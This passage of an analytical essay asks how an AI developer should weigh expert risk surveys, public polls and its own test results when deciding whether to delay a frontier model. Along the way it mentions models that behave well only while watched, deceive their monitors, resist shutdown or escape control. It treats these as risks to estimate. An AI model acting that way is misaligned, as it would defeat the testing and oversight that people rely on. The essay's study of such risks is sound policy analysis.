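The effect on small probabilities can be large. If the developer and the researchers had both started at 0.1% and then moved up to 1% and 5% on entirely separate evidence, Kahn's rule for independent experts would give a combined estimate of about 35%. If both had started at 10% and moved down to those same estimates, it would give about 0.5%. Neither case is realistic, since AI companies and researchers draw on much of the same work, so something close to an average is probably right. But a developer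 should find out what each estimate is based on before using a formula to combine them.

The result is still an estimate for AI in general. If the developer attributed a hundredth of the total risk to its next model and kept that share fixed, raising the total from 1% to 2.25% would raise the model's figure from 0.01% to 0.0225%.

### Good and bad reasons to discount the experts

The best reason for a developer to disagree with the experts' estimate is that it knows something they don't. Elga describes a man who has been seeding the clouds to make rain. His local forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her figure or ignore it.

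A developer with unpublished test results should ask how far those results would move the outside experts. Suppose a safe model would pass the tests 90% of the time, and a dangerous one would pass 50% of the time because it might behave well while people are watching. An expert who began with a 5% chance that the model was dangerous should lower it to 2.8% after a pass. If the developer thinks its tests distinguish safe models from dangerous ones better than that, it can check by showing the results to outside evaluators in confidence and asking for their estimates before and after.

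Private information can raise a developer's estimate of the risk as well as lower it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the big AI companies work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders can't see. Amodei became more worried in 2026 partly because of what he saw in AI systems. An outside expert who learned what he knew might raise her estimate too.

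Knowing its own system gives a developer only a narrow reason to discount outside opinion. In a variant of Christensen's restaurant example, a friend calculates that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. It is reasonable to dismiss that answer because a simple and very reliable check rules it out, and the friend evidently hasn't done the check. A developer can likewise dismiss a critic's estimate if it assumes that the developer's model has internet access when it has none. But no check that simple and reliable shows that the risk from AI is 1% rather than 5%.

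An extinction estimate also combines several judgements, and a company's engineers are experts on only some of them. They may know better than anyone whether their model can deceive its monitors, but they have no special knowledge of how governments would respond or whether a rival would copy the model carelessly. Penn State's *Expert Judgments* recommends breaking a complex judgement into simpler ones. The developer could then give its engineers' views a large weight on the question of deception and a small weight on the others.

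Companies may also say that they have already considered the experts' arguments. This is a bad reason for not moving their estimate if the leaders simply read the arguments and found them weak. Their opinion of the arguments is part of the disagreement, and by Christensen's principle they can't use it to show that the researchers are wrong. It is a good reason if their 1% already includes a move towards the researchers. A developer whose own analysis pointed to 0.2%, and which then gave the survey equal weight, would already have arrived at about 1%, and going on to 2.25% would count the survey twice. Leaders can avoid this mistake by writing down an estimate before they look at any survey.

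Statements and interviews can also repeat opinions that a survey has already counted. If a researcher answers a survey, signs an open letter and appears on television, the developer should count that as one opinion.

### Is the developer's own judgement skewed?

A company's financial interest is a reason to trust its reassurances less. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who compared reports on new cancer drugs in 1999. They found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap could have causes other than bias, since companies may pay for studies of their most promising drugs. But a reader who knew only who funded a study would be right to trust a favourable report from a company less, and to take an unfavourable one very seriously.

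Hiring can skew a company's judgement even if nobody thinks about money. If five equally able researchers put the risk at 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%, their median estimate is 5%. If the two most worried refuse to work on frontier models, the median of the remaining three is 1%. This is the same gap as the one between the developer and the survey, even though nobody at the company knows anything that outsiders don't. Resignations like Jacob Coxon's have the same effect.

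It is hard to tell how strong this selection is. In Field's survey, respondents rated their agreement with the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. But fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry, and in the much larger AI Impacts survey, industry and academic researchers gave the same median for extinction risk. Some frontier companies also attract people who are unusually worried, such as Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. Such employees may share the belief that building the technology is justified anyway, which could affect how they read a borderline test result.

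People who worry about AI risk are more likely to become safety specialists, which is a reason not to treat them as a neutral panel, but it doesn't cancel out the developer's own bias in the other direction. A developer would therefore struggle to defend giving outside researchers' estimates only a quarter of the weight unless independent people who had seen its evidence agreed with it.

### What does the public know?

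Members of the public can add little to a developer's estimate of the probability of extinction. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that averaging works only if enough of the crowd is informed. If everyone in France guessed the size of India's economy, the average would probably be far off. Most people have no information of their own about whether a future AI system could escape control. Many of those who worry about it have heard warnings from experts whose views the developer has already counted.

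People know more about what is happening to them. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of US AI experts are positive about AI's effect on jobs, against 23% of the public. The experts know what the models can do, but an accountant or a translator may know better which parts of her work a client would hand over to one, so understanding AI is not enough to make the experts right about jobs. Anthropic surveyed 81,000 users of its Claude models and found that economic worries were greater among people in occupations where Claude does more of the work. This suggests that the worries are partly a response to something real, though it doesn't prove that those jobs will disappear. The same applies to fraud and fake videos, because people can describe what has already reached them.

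Polls are also direct evidence about trust. In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. Low trust can affect the risk, because a safety plan that depends on people heeding a company's warning will work less well if few of them believe the company. Low trust doesn't prove, however, that the companies are untrustworthy.

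People know what they value and how much risk they are willing to run. A researcher may be better than a bus driver at judging whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 5%, but that doesn't make her better at judging whether 1% is acceptable in return for earlier cures. For this reason, Penn State advises organisers to keep technical and value judgements apart. The question "Should AI slow down?" mixes the two, so the answers are hard to use as evidence about either. Asking people what chance of disaster they would accept would separate them better, though the answers would still depend heavily on the wording.

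A public poll is good evidence about what people want, what they fear and whom they trust, and fair evidence about harms they meet in daily life. It is very weak evidence about whether a model would resist being shut down or how likely extinction is. If the share of Americans worried about human survival rose from 73% to 90% next year, a developer would learn something important about Americans, but it should barely change its estimate of the risk unless those Americans had learned something new about AI.

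## Can polls give a developer democratic authority to stop or to go on?

Quinnipiac found in September that 77% of Americans wanted AI companies to stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of their systems. A developer could delay its next model and announce that it was doing what the public had decided. A rival could speed up and say the same, since most Americans also want the United States to keep its lead in AI. Both companies would be claiming that the public had authorised them to act, which goes further than claiming to know what people want.

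### Why being right is not enough

Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, starts *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) from the fact that people who share a society disagree about how to run it. Everyone is fallible and biased towards their own interests and experience. Someone who imposes her view on the rest, even a good one, treats her judgement as worth more than theirs. Christiano argues that people can see that they count as equals only if they have an equal say in common decisions. People who lose a vote therefore have a reason to accept the result, within limits. For example, a majority has no authority to take away a minority's basic liberties.

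In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund asks anyone who claims a right to rule because they know best, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour should give up smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to confiscate his cigarettes. Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what governments should do. But he argues that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and that nobody should have to obey someone whose claim to expertise they could reasonably reject.

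Good safety tests therefore don't entitle a developer to decide for everyone whether to run a risk. An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, disputes the common argument that tech companies may decide alone because only they have the knowledge and speed to win an AI arms race on the public's behalf. Their knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but not to let them decide alone.

Estlund's question applies to expert surveys as well. Even if AI researchers all agreed on the chance of extinction and were correct, they would have no special right to decide for everyone else whether that risk was acceptable. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the leading approach to studying existential risk is undemocratic and rests on ethical assumptions that most people don't share. A developer that held back because safety specialists were worried might be acting wisely, but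 it couldn't call the decision democratic.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate two reasons for letting affected people decide which values AI systems follow: their decisions may be better, and taking part protects them from illegitimate authority. Estlund thinks a procedure needs something of both. A coin toss treats everyone equally, but nobody would use one to decide a murder trial. A jury's verdict has authority even when mistaken, because the jurors heard the evidence under fair rules that tend to work better than chance. If a reporter had stopped the same twelve people outside the courthouse and asked whether the defendant looked guilty, their answers would have had no authority.

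### What a poll lacks

A pollster is in much the same position as that reporter. A pollster chooses the wording alone, whereas in a referendum officials fix it in advance and both sides campaign on it. In September, two pollsters asked similar questions and got results 22 points apart. Respondents know their answers won't decide anything, so they have little reason to study the subject first, and nobody could vote them out if the policy they favoured went badly. A poll doesn't settle the matter either, because another pollster can publish a different result the following week and there is no rule for deciding which one counts.

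Asking only a small sample of people is less of a problem than it looks. Quinnipiac questioned about one American adult in 220,000, but random selection gives nearly everyone a similar chance of being picked. Ancient Athens also used random selection, filling most of its public offices by lot. A deliberative poll has a stronger claim to democratic authority because its participants hear the arguments before they answer. But its result still binds no one unless somebody with the authority to act has agreed in advance to follow it.

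People who answer a poll also don't get a hearing. Someone who tells Quinnipiac that AI should slow down can't explain why and won't get a reply from the companies. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that affected people are owed a hearing whether or not it improves the outcome, because listening to them is part of treating them as equals. It cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. The paper acknowledges that people may instead have thought it fairer because they found the division hard to improve.

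### Risking lives without asking

Polls could still matter to a developer's right to go ahead, even though they aren't votes. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. This would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has an even stronger duty of restraint. He acknowledges that the possible benefits of AI are far greater than five minutes saved, but the possible loss is also far greater. Nobody knows the probability of that loss, and the company has asked almost none of the eight billion people concerned.

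Most people see a difference between risking their own life and risking someone else's. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, utilitarian ethics has trouble explaining this difference because a large enough benefit to one person can always justify a harm to another. Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers instead accept a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm. But such a right can't cover every risk, or it would forbid driving to work. Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm would still violate someone's rights, and philosophers haven't agreed on an answer.

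One compromise between banning risky activities and allowing them freely is to allow those that are very beneficial, as long as the people they harm are compensated. Endörfer, who writes on the ethics of risk, expects compensation to be an important part of any such compromise. This works for cars and chemical plants, but after human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate.

Another way is to set a limit on the acceptable chance of extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave his as 2%, meaning that he would not halt AI development if the chance were lower, because humanity faces other threats that AI might help it survive. Häggström, who discusses this figure, doesn't give his own limit but thinks current risks are far above it. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than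 not be extinct after 35 releases (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%). When a chief executive picks the limit, people can reasonably ask why he should be the one to decide.

Human rights law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that no aim, however legitimate, could justify AI development that led to human extinction. But this standard depends on whether the catastrophe occurs, so it doesn't establish what chance of catastrophe a company may take beforehand.

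Doctors deal with much of this problem by asking each patient for consent. Häggström explains that this can't work here because no large project would ever go ahead if everyone had a veto. Even if only one person in a million objected, 8,000 people would veto a project that affected the whole world. Without a veto, some people would be exposed to a risk they never accepted. He concludes that the companies need collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. The 2026 midterms did not meet both of these conditions.

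A poll can't provide consent, but it can show that a company has no grounds for presuming it. When three-quarters of respondents tell Quinnipiac that companies should stop or slow down, it is hard for a developer to maintain that people have accepted the risk because they use its products every day.

Consultation has a similar role in American rules for emergency medicine research. Researchers may sometimes test a treatment on unconscious patients, who can't consent, but they must first consult the community the patients will come from, often partly by telephone survey. An ethics board considers the results and may change or refuse the trial, but they don't count as any patient's consent. No such board has power over an AI company's releases. At a minimum, the company owes the public an explanation of why people who have not agreed to the risk should bear it, and good test results are only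 part of that explanation.

### Does a company need permission to wait?

A company that postpones its own model isn't ruling anyone, so it doesn't have to answer Estlund's question, just as a bakery doesn't need a mandate from the town to close on Sundays. It can wait because of a poll, an expert survey or its own doubts, none of which needs democratic authority. But releasing a dangerous model exposes other people to the danger, so a company that does this needs to justify itself to them.

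Waiting can also lead to deaths, though. In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people will die because of a delay, and they will not have been consulted either.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a third of these deaths, and that a six-week delay in training one model postpones all of that progress by six weeks. The delay would then lead to about 2.3 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average, counting only people alive today. The real postponement would probably be much shorter than six weeks, because research continues while a training run waits. But nobody can measure such a small change in extinction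 risk, so this rough calculation can't show that a particular delay is worthwhile.

It also treats all deaths alike, while many people think it is worse to put someone in danger than to fail to rescue them. AI companies didn't cause the patients' illnesses, but they would create the new risk. Even so, a company with a finished cure would need a good reason to withhold it. But a general-purpose model that might speed up medical research is much further from saving any particular patient, and a company can keep offering its existing models to medical researchers while it delays the next one.

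Companies also reply that waiting is risky because a less careful rival or an authoritarian state will develop the technology first. If true, this could be a good reason to go ahead, but it doesn't give the company any authority to do so, and every developer can say the same about the others.

The asymmetry also disappears when companies hold back together. If all the bakeries in town agree to close on Sundays, residents can't buy bread that day, and they may fairly ask who decided that. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want the companies to set a joint ceiling on the intelligence of their systems and to put safeguards in place each time before they raise it. The limits might be sensible, but a few companies would be deciding for everyone how capable AI may become and when. Such a restriction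 needs public authority even though it is cautious. A poll can give companies a reason to ask legislators for that authority, but it can't replace a law.

### When the public and the government disagree

Most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, but in September President Trump rejected a slowdown. Hendrix reported that Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins", though he allowed for guardrails.

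Voters choose officials to handle questions that never came up in the campaign, and they can remove them afterwards. Trump was not elected on the question of how fast to train AI models, but that doesn't cancel his authority to handle it, and neither does a poll. If a poll did, a government would lose its right to act whenever it did something unpopular.

Trump declined to slow the industry down, but he didn't order any company to hurry. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made this explicit when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the two companies were the frontier, so the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. But he told them to stop asking for an approval process and for a suspension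 of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

The administration has therefore left the decision to developers, even those that want to defer to it. A developer that held back on its own would defy neither the president nor the polls.

Sacks is right that a company needs no one's permission to slow down. His argument is weaker for the industry as a whole, because the companies face the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described in July. If Sacks meant that the companies should agree with one another to slow down, their agreement might break antitrust law, which he wants left alone. Felstead had warned of that legal risk in June, after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause.

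He would rather leave discipline to the market and to product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a product that harmed them. From 9 December, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless. This should make companies more careful. But liability is a poor safeguard against the largest disasters, because a lawsuit needs a surviving victim and a company that can pay.

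Others think that companies already have too much control over the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but not that the AI industry should regulate itself. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them when they got in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires banks to have supervisors, whose power comes from the threat of heavy fines. He expects evaluators to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers sitting next to them, and says that if they earn the same, the money will come from people invested in the company.

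This is a good reason not to let a chief executive write the rules for his industry, but it doesn't count against his delaying his own company's model. The same reasoning implies that Amodei and his rivals shouldn't decide how quickly AI develops, yet they do so every time they start a training run.

If the company defers to the public, it has to slow down, but it can't tell from the polls by how much or until when. If it defers to the administration, it is free to slow down or go on. If it defers to neither, it can use evidence that outsiders lack, but then nobody outside can correct it.

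A binding government decision would make the answer clearer. If Congress banned a model after an open debate, a developer would have to obey even if polls favoured release. If Congress licensed the model, the developer would have far better authority to go ahead than any poll could give it, though in most circumstances it would still be free to wait. Congress has so far done neither. A developer can hold back without a ban or a licence. If it goes ahead, it can say that it is acting legally, but not that the public has agreed to the risk.

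### Who is missing from the polls?

Even a licence from Congress would come from a body that represents only Americans. A common view holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) argued that, taken seriously, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. That seems absurd for most decisions, but it fits a decision that risks human extinction, because extinction would affect everyone. No existing institution could hold such a vote. A developer could commission polls in India, Nigeria and Brazil, which would at least show whether people there share Americans' wish for a slower pace.

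Future people can't answer a poll, but some of their interests are fairly clear. Whether a cancer cure arrives in 2035 or 2036 will hardly matter to someone born in 2100, but extinction before then would mean she was never born. This favours caution, unless delay leaves humanity exposed to other threats for longer, as Aaronson feared. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁶ future humans on Earth, at which even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean ten billion lives lost on average. But he has come to see such calculations as a detour, since AI might kill people who are alive now.

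Some of the people who would gain most from faster progress are too few to show up in most polls. About 30,000 Americans, or one adult in 9,000, have ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Most polls the size of Quinnipiac's would therefore include nobody who has it. If one did, the patient's answer would count the same as that of a healthy person with no strong view. Christiano's case for an equal say depends on people having roughly equal stakes in the decision, and here they don't. Some patients may not want AI to speed up, since they would also die in a catastrophe and may have children.

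In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against treating democracy as a way to discover what the good majority wants and make everyone else go along. In a constitutional democracy, courts and rights give minorities some protection from the majority. A company that followed the polls would have to protect minorities itself, for example by asking patients' groups what they would lose from a delay.

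### Would more public involvement help?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He objects that wider participation meets no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that cause injustice, creates moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the calls.

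Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, set out the reasoning behind the objection about legitimacy. Participation is slow and expensive and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It might be justified if AI coerced people, affected their lives pervasively or drew them into new systems of cooperation, but Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these. For example, a court that uses sentencing software was already coercive before it had the software. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that medicine, finance and the courts now depend on AI so heavily that people can't opt out of it, which is also a kind of coercion.

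Himmelreich's argument may hold for a hospital's scheduling program, but it doesn't carry over to the decision discussed here, because a system that could end human life would have as pervasive an effect as anything can, and no one could opt out. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they accept that democratization may have drawbacks.

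Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For frontier AI, that could mean a regulator that answers to elected legislators. Unlike a poll, the regulator could read a developer's confidential test results, hold public hearings, hear from patients as well as worried researchers, and make a decision that binds every company. It would also meet much of Karpf's objection, as long as the companies didn't capture it.

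### What have companies asked the public?

AI companies often talk about democratizing AI, but they don't always mean giving people a say. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings: wider access to AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider spread of its profits, and shared control over how to govern it. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* (Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues) opens with the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s toy that let families have real uranium at home but gave them no say in nuclear policy.

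A few projects have asked the public what rules AI systems should follow. In 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in how the public could help set these rules, such as how an assistant should handle disputed views. It said the results were not meant to bind its decisions, at least at that stage. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle, on disability rights, to the written rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and it changed some of its rules afterwards.

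Public input therefore had some effect on how chatbots behave, but none of these projects let people decide whether the company should build or release a model. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that people invited to take part by developers often can't choose to refuse a system altogether. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale, which classes consulting people without giving them power as tokenism. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) similarly criticizes the OpenAI and Anthropic projects, which it finds took the meaning of democracy more seriously than most but didn't critically examine who holds power.

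Companies have considered going further. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board, but as of 2026 the public has no vote on OpenAI's board members.

A developer could ask a citizens' assembly whether to postpone a particular model by six months, and promise in advance to wait if the assembly said so. This wouldn't require a world election. The members would come from several countries and have confidential access to the developer's test results. The developer can hand over this choice because it is already free to wait. If the assembly told it to go ahead, the developer would know that well-informed people found the risk acceptable, but a few hundred people couldn't consent on behalf of everyone else.

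## How should a developer count these opinions when it decides?

No developer has yet let a citizens' assembly decide on a release. A developer's leaders usually have to decide using a few polls, an expert survey, some open letters and their own test results. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity for this situation. Under this principle, anyone who could take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. They can do this by deliberating together, by correcting their own judgement, or by deferring to the group on moral grounds.

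### Deliberating together

If everyone who could act shares data and reasoning before acting, the disagreement may disappear. American biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on how the research should proceed.

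AI companies have no such forum. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a joint framework for pacing.

An expert survey adds little to a discussion because it gives estimates without the reasoning, but organisers can use it to invite people from both ends of the range of estimates. A poll can bring up harms that engineers might skip, such as lost jobs. A statement shows who is willing to talk, and some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* also published their reasons.

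Outsiders who know something relevant belong in the discussion even if they can't build the system. Bostrom and colleagues warned in 2013 that a principle that helps powerful groups coordinate can be bad for everyone else. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which does less harm if its members struggle to cooperate. AI companies that met in private to discuss safety might settle on whatever suited them, and including outsiders guards against this.

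Discussion may also fail to produce agreement. Bostrom and colleagues expected some disagreements to remain even after people had shared all their information, and forecasters who argued about AI risk for months in 2022 and 2023 still disagreed afterward.

### Correcting one's own judgement

A developer can also make the correction described earlier without talking to anyone, by asking what it would believe if every other capable developer had considered the same step and decided against it.

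*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* includes an example that shows how much it helps to take others' silence into account. Any of fifteen scientists could publish the same risky paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each scientist judges correctly 75% of the time. If they all act on their own impressions, a harmful paper comes out almost 99% of the time. If they all take into account that the others haven't published, a scientist who thinks the paper is good should publish it only about 15% of the time. The chance that a harmful paper comes out then falls to about 43%, but a good paper stays unpublished about 18% of the time. With a majority vote, the chance of either mistake is under 2%.

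The correction is therefore much better than nothing, though still much worse than a vote. It also applies only to people who could have acted and chose not to. A poll contributes nothing here because its respondents haven't declined to release anything, and neither does the silence of a rival with no comparable model. An expert survey helps somewhat because it shows how widely informed estimates vary. The more they vary, the more a developer should distrust an optimistic one. The most useful evidence would be a rival's statement that it had held back a comparable model, along with its reasons.

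### Deferring on moral grounds

A developer can also keep its opinion and decline to act on it. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an absurd rule would work, such as letting only the tallest person decide, because the decision would no longer fall to the most optimistic. In the earlier example of five developers and a harmful project, the tallest-decides rule would cut the chance of a launch from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote would cut it to about 3%. They propose three more acceptable norms:

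- Follow existing laws and customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone followed them.
- Promote a majority vote among those who could act, and accept the result.
- If there is no vote, imagine one, and go ahead only if a majority would be in favour.

The first norm is little help with frontier AI. When each country follows its own law, the most permissive country decides for the world.

Open statements matter most for the imagined vote. After September, a developer could predict that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company would vote for a slower pace and that Zuckerberg would probably vote against it. A vote on one company's next model would be harder to predict, because its rivals would gain from blocking the model whatever they thought of the risk. An expert survey can show how people with no stake in any of the companies might vote.

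The public's claim to belong in the group is strongest under moral deference, because moral deference is about who may decide and doesn't depend on who knows most. A poll is a rough substitute for the public's vote, with all the weaknesses that keep it from conferring authority. Bostrom and colleagues don't settle who belongs in the group, but they give one reason to exclude somebody who is able to act. If five nations could each cool the planet and one of them wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result, the other four could fairly leave it out. An AI company that refuses to be bound has an equally weak claim to vote on other companies' releases, though those companies would still have to plan for what it might do.

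### When is waiting worth it?

A simple rule can help a developer decide how worried to be before waiting and how long to wait, since the principle of conformity doesn't specify either. Let *p* be the chance that going ahead now causes a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, *B* the loss from waiting, and *r* the share of the risk that waiting removes.

Going ahead has an expected loss of *pL*. Waiting leaves a loss of (1 − *r*)*pL* and adds the cost *B*. Waiting is therefore better when *pL* > (1 − *r*)*pL* + *B*, which simplifies to:

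*rpL* > *B*

In other words, the developer should wait if *p* is above *B*/(*rL*). With *B* = 1 and *L* = 100, this gives:

| Share of the risk that waiting removes (*r*) | Wait if *p* is above | Developer's estimate: 1% | Outside estimate: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Borderline | Wait |
| 0.5 | 2% | Go ahead | Wait |
| 0.1 | 10% | Go ahead | Go ahead |

If waiting removes half the risk, replacing an estimate of 1% with one of 5% changes the decision from releasing to waiting. If waiting removes only a tenth of the risk, both estimates favor release, so a developer could agree with the worried experts and still go ahead.

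So *r* can matter as much as *p*, yet people argue about it far less. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. In Gan's scenario, which is fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the risk every 2.9 months. Six weeks of this would remove about 28% of the risk, or 17% if the research were only 57% as productive. A company that delays one training run and otherwise carries on as before should expect a smaller reduction, and *r* could be close to zero if nobody uses the extra time.

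The harm from waiting is just as hard to estimate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Suppose it would prevent all of them, and that each day of delay postpones this by a day. About 1% of the people now alive would die in fifteen and a half months, so a delay of that length would match *B* = 1 and *L* = 100. About 0.09% would die in six weeks. With *r* at 28%, a six-week delay would be worthwhile for any *p* above about 0.3%, even on these assumptions, which make waiting look very harmful.

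This paper mostly argues against long delays, although Bostrom is known for warning about AI risk. In its simplest model, launching superintelligence at once increases people's life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, because success would give them about 1,400 more years instead of 40. But that model compares launching at once with never launching, which is not the choice facing a developer considering a six-week delay. In the models that allow waiting, launching early is favoured when the initial risk is low, or when safety progress is so slow that waiting achieves little. These results count only people who are alive now. If future generations count too, *L* is far larger and the threshold is much lower.

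The rule also has to count losses to the world rather than losses to the company. *B* includes patients who die waiting for a cure but not revenue that moves from one company to another. An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even larger ones. A company that counts its own gains and losses instead will therefore tend to release too early, even if its estimate of *p* is perfect.

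Expert surveys mainly help the developer estimate *p*, once it has decided how much of the total risk comes from the model. Open statements mainly help it estimate *r*, because waiting removes more of the risk if rivals wait too. Polls help it estimate *B* and *L*, because people know better than a company does how much they mind a cure arriving later or a small chance of disaster.

A pollster could measure *B*/*L* directly by asking people for the largest chance of catastrophe they would accept to get AI's benefits fifteen months sooner. If the typical answer was one in a thousand, *B*/*L* would be 0.001 instead of 0.01, and every threshold in the table would be ten times lower. The answers would depend heavily on the wording, as answers about small probabilities do, but they would still be more useful to a developer than another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

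### Four policies for one release

Suppose a developer has finished testing a model, and its leaders estimate a 1% chance that releasing it would cause a catastrophe. No published survey covers an individual model, so they show the test results to a panel of outside specialists, whose median estimate is 5%. More safety work would halve the risk, so with *B* = 1 and *L* = 100 the threshold is 2%. In a poll that explains the choice and its drawbacks, 70% of adults say they would rather the company waited.

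| Policy | Decision | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore outside opinion | Release, because 1% is below 2% | The company's own tests |
| Treat opinion as evidence only | Wait if the panel gets equal weight (2.25%); release if it gets a quarter (1.5%) | New evidence, or a different weight |
| Let a large majority shift the burden of proof | Wait until the panel's estimate is below 2% | Tests that persuade the panel |
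| Give a large majority a veto | Wait | A poll with a different result |

Ignoring outside opinion makes sense only if the leaders' judgement is far more reliable than the panel's. That assumption is hard to defend when the panel has seen the same test results and owns no shares in the company.

Treating opinion as evidence is better, but the decision then depends on how much weight the developer chooses to give it. The poll has almost no effect, because 70% of adults don't know whether this model is dangerous. Even if they had all favoured release, the developer would have decided the same way.

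A majority can shift the burden of proof without knowing anything about the model. The poll doesn't change the estimates, but it changes which one has to pass the test. If most people are content, the developer can use its own combined estimate. If a large majority objects, it must satisfy outsiders who have seen the evidence. Airlines already have to show that a plane is airworthy, without passengers having to prove that it will crash. In the Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggests that AI companies could measure success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing.

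The developer can also end its wait by running more tests. Suppose the new tests are like the ones considered earlier, which a dangerous model would still pass half the time. One pass should lower the panel's estimate from 5% to 2.8%, and a second, independent pass should lower it to 1.6%, which is below the threshold. If the second test has the same blind spots as the first, passing it is much weaker evidence.

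With a veto, the developer would have to keep waiting at 1.6%, or at 0.01%, until public opinion changed. A veto also creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the other four support. If any one of five polls could block a release, and each independently had a 16% chance of wrongly finding a majority against a good one, a good release would be blocked 58% of the time.

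Shifting the burden of proof is the most defensible of the four, because the company imposes the risk and outsiders can check its case. Its weak point is the panel, since some specialists may be impossible to persuade. In the 2023 collaboration, eight weeks of argument lowered the worried group's estimate only from 25% to 20%. The company should therefore choose members with a range of views, use their median, and say in advance what evidence would be enough.

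### What if a less careful rival goes ahead?

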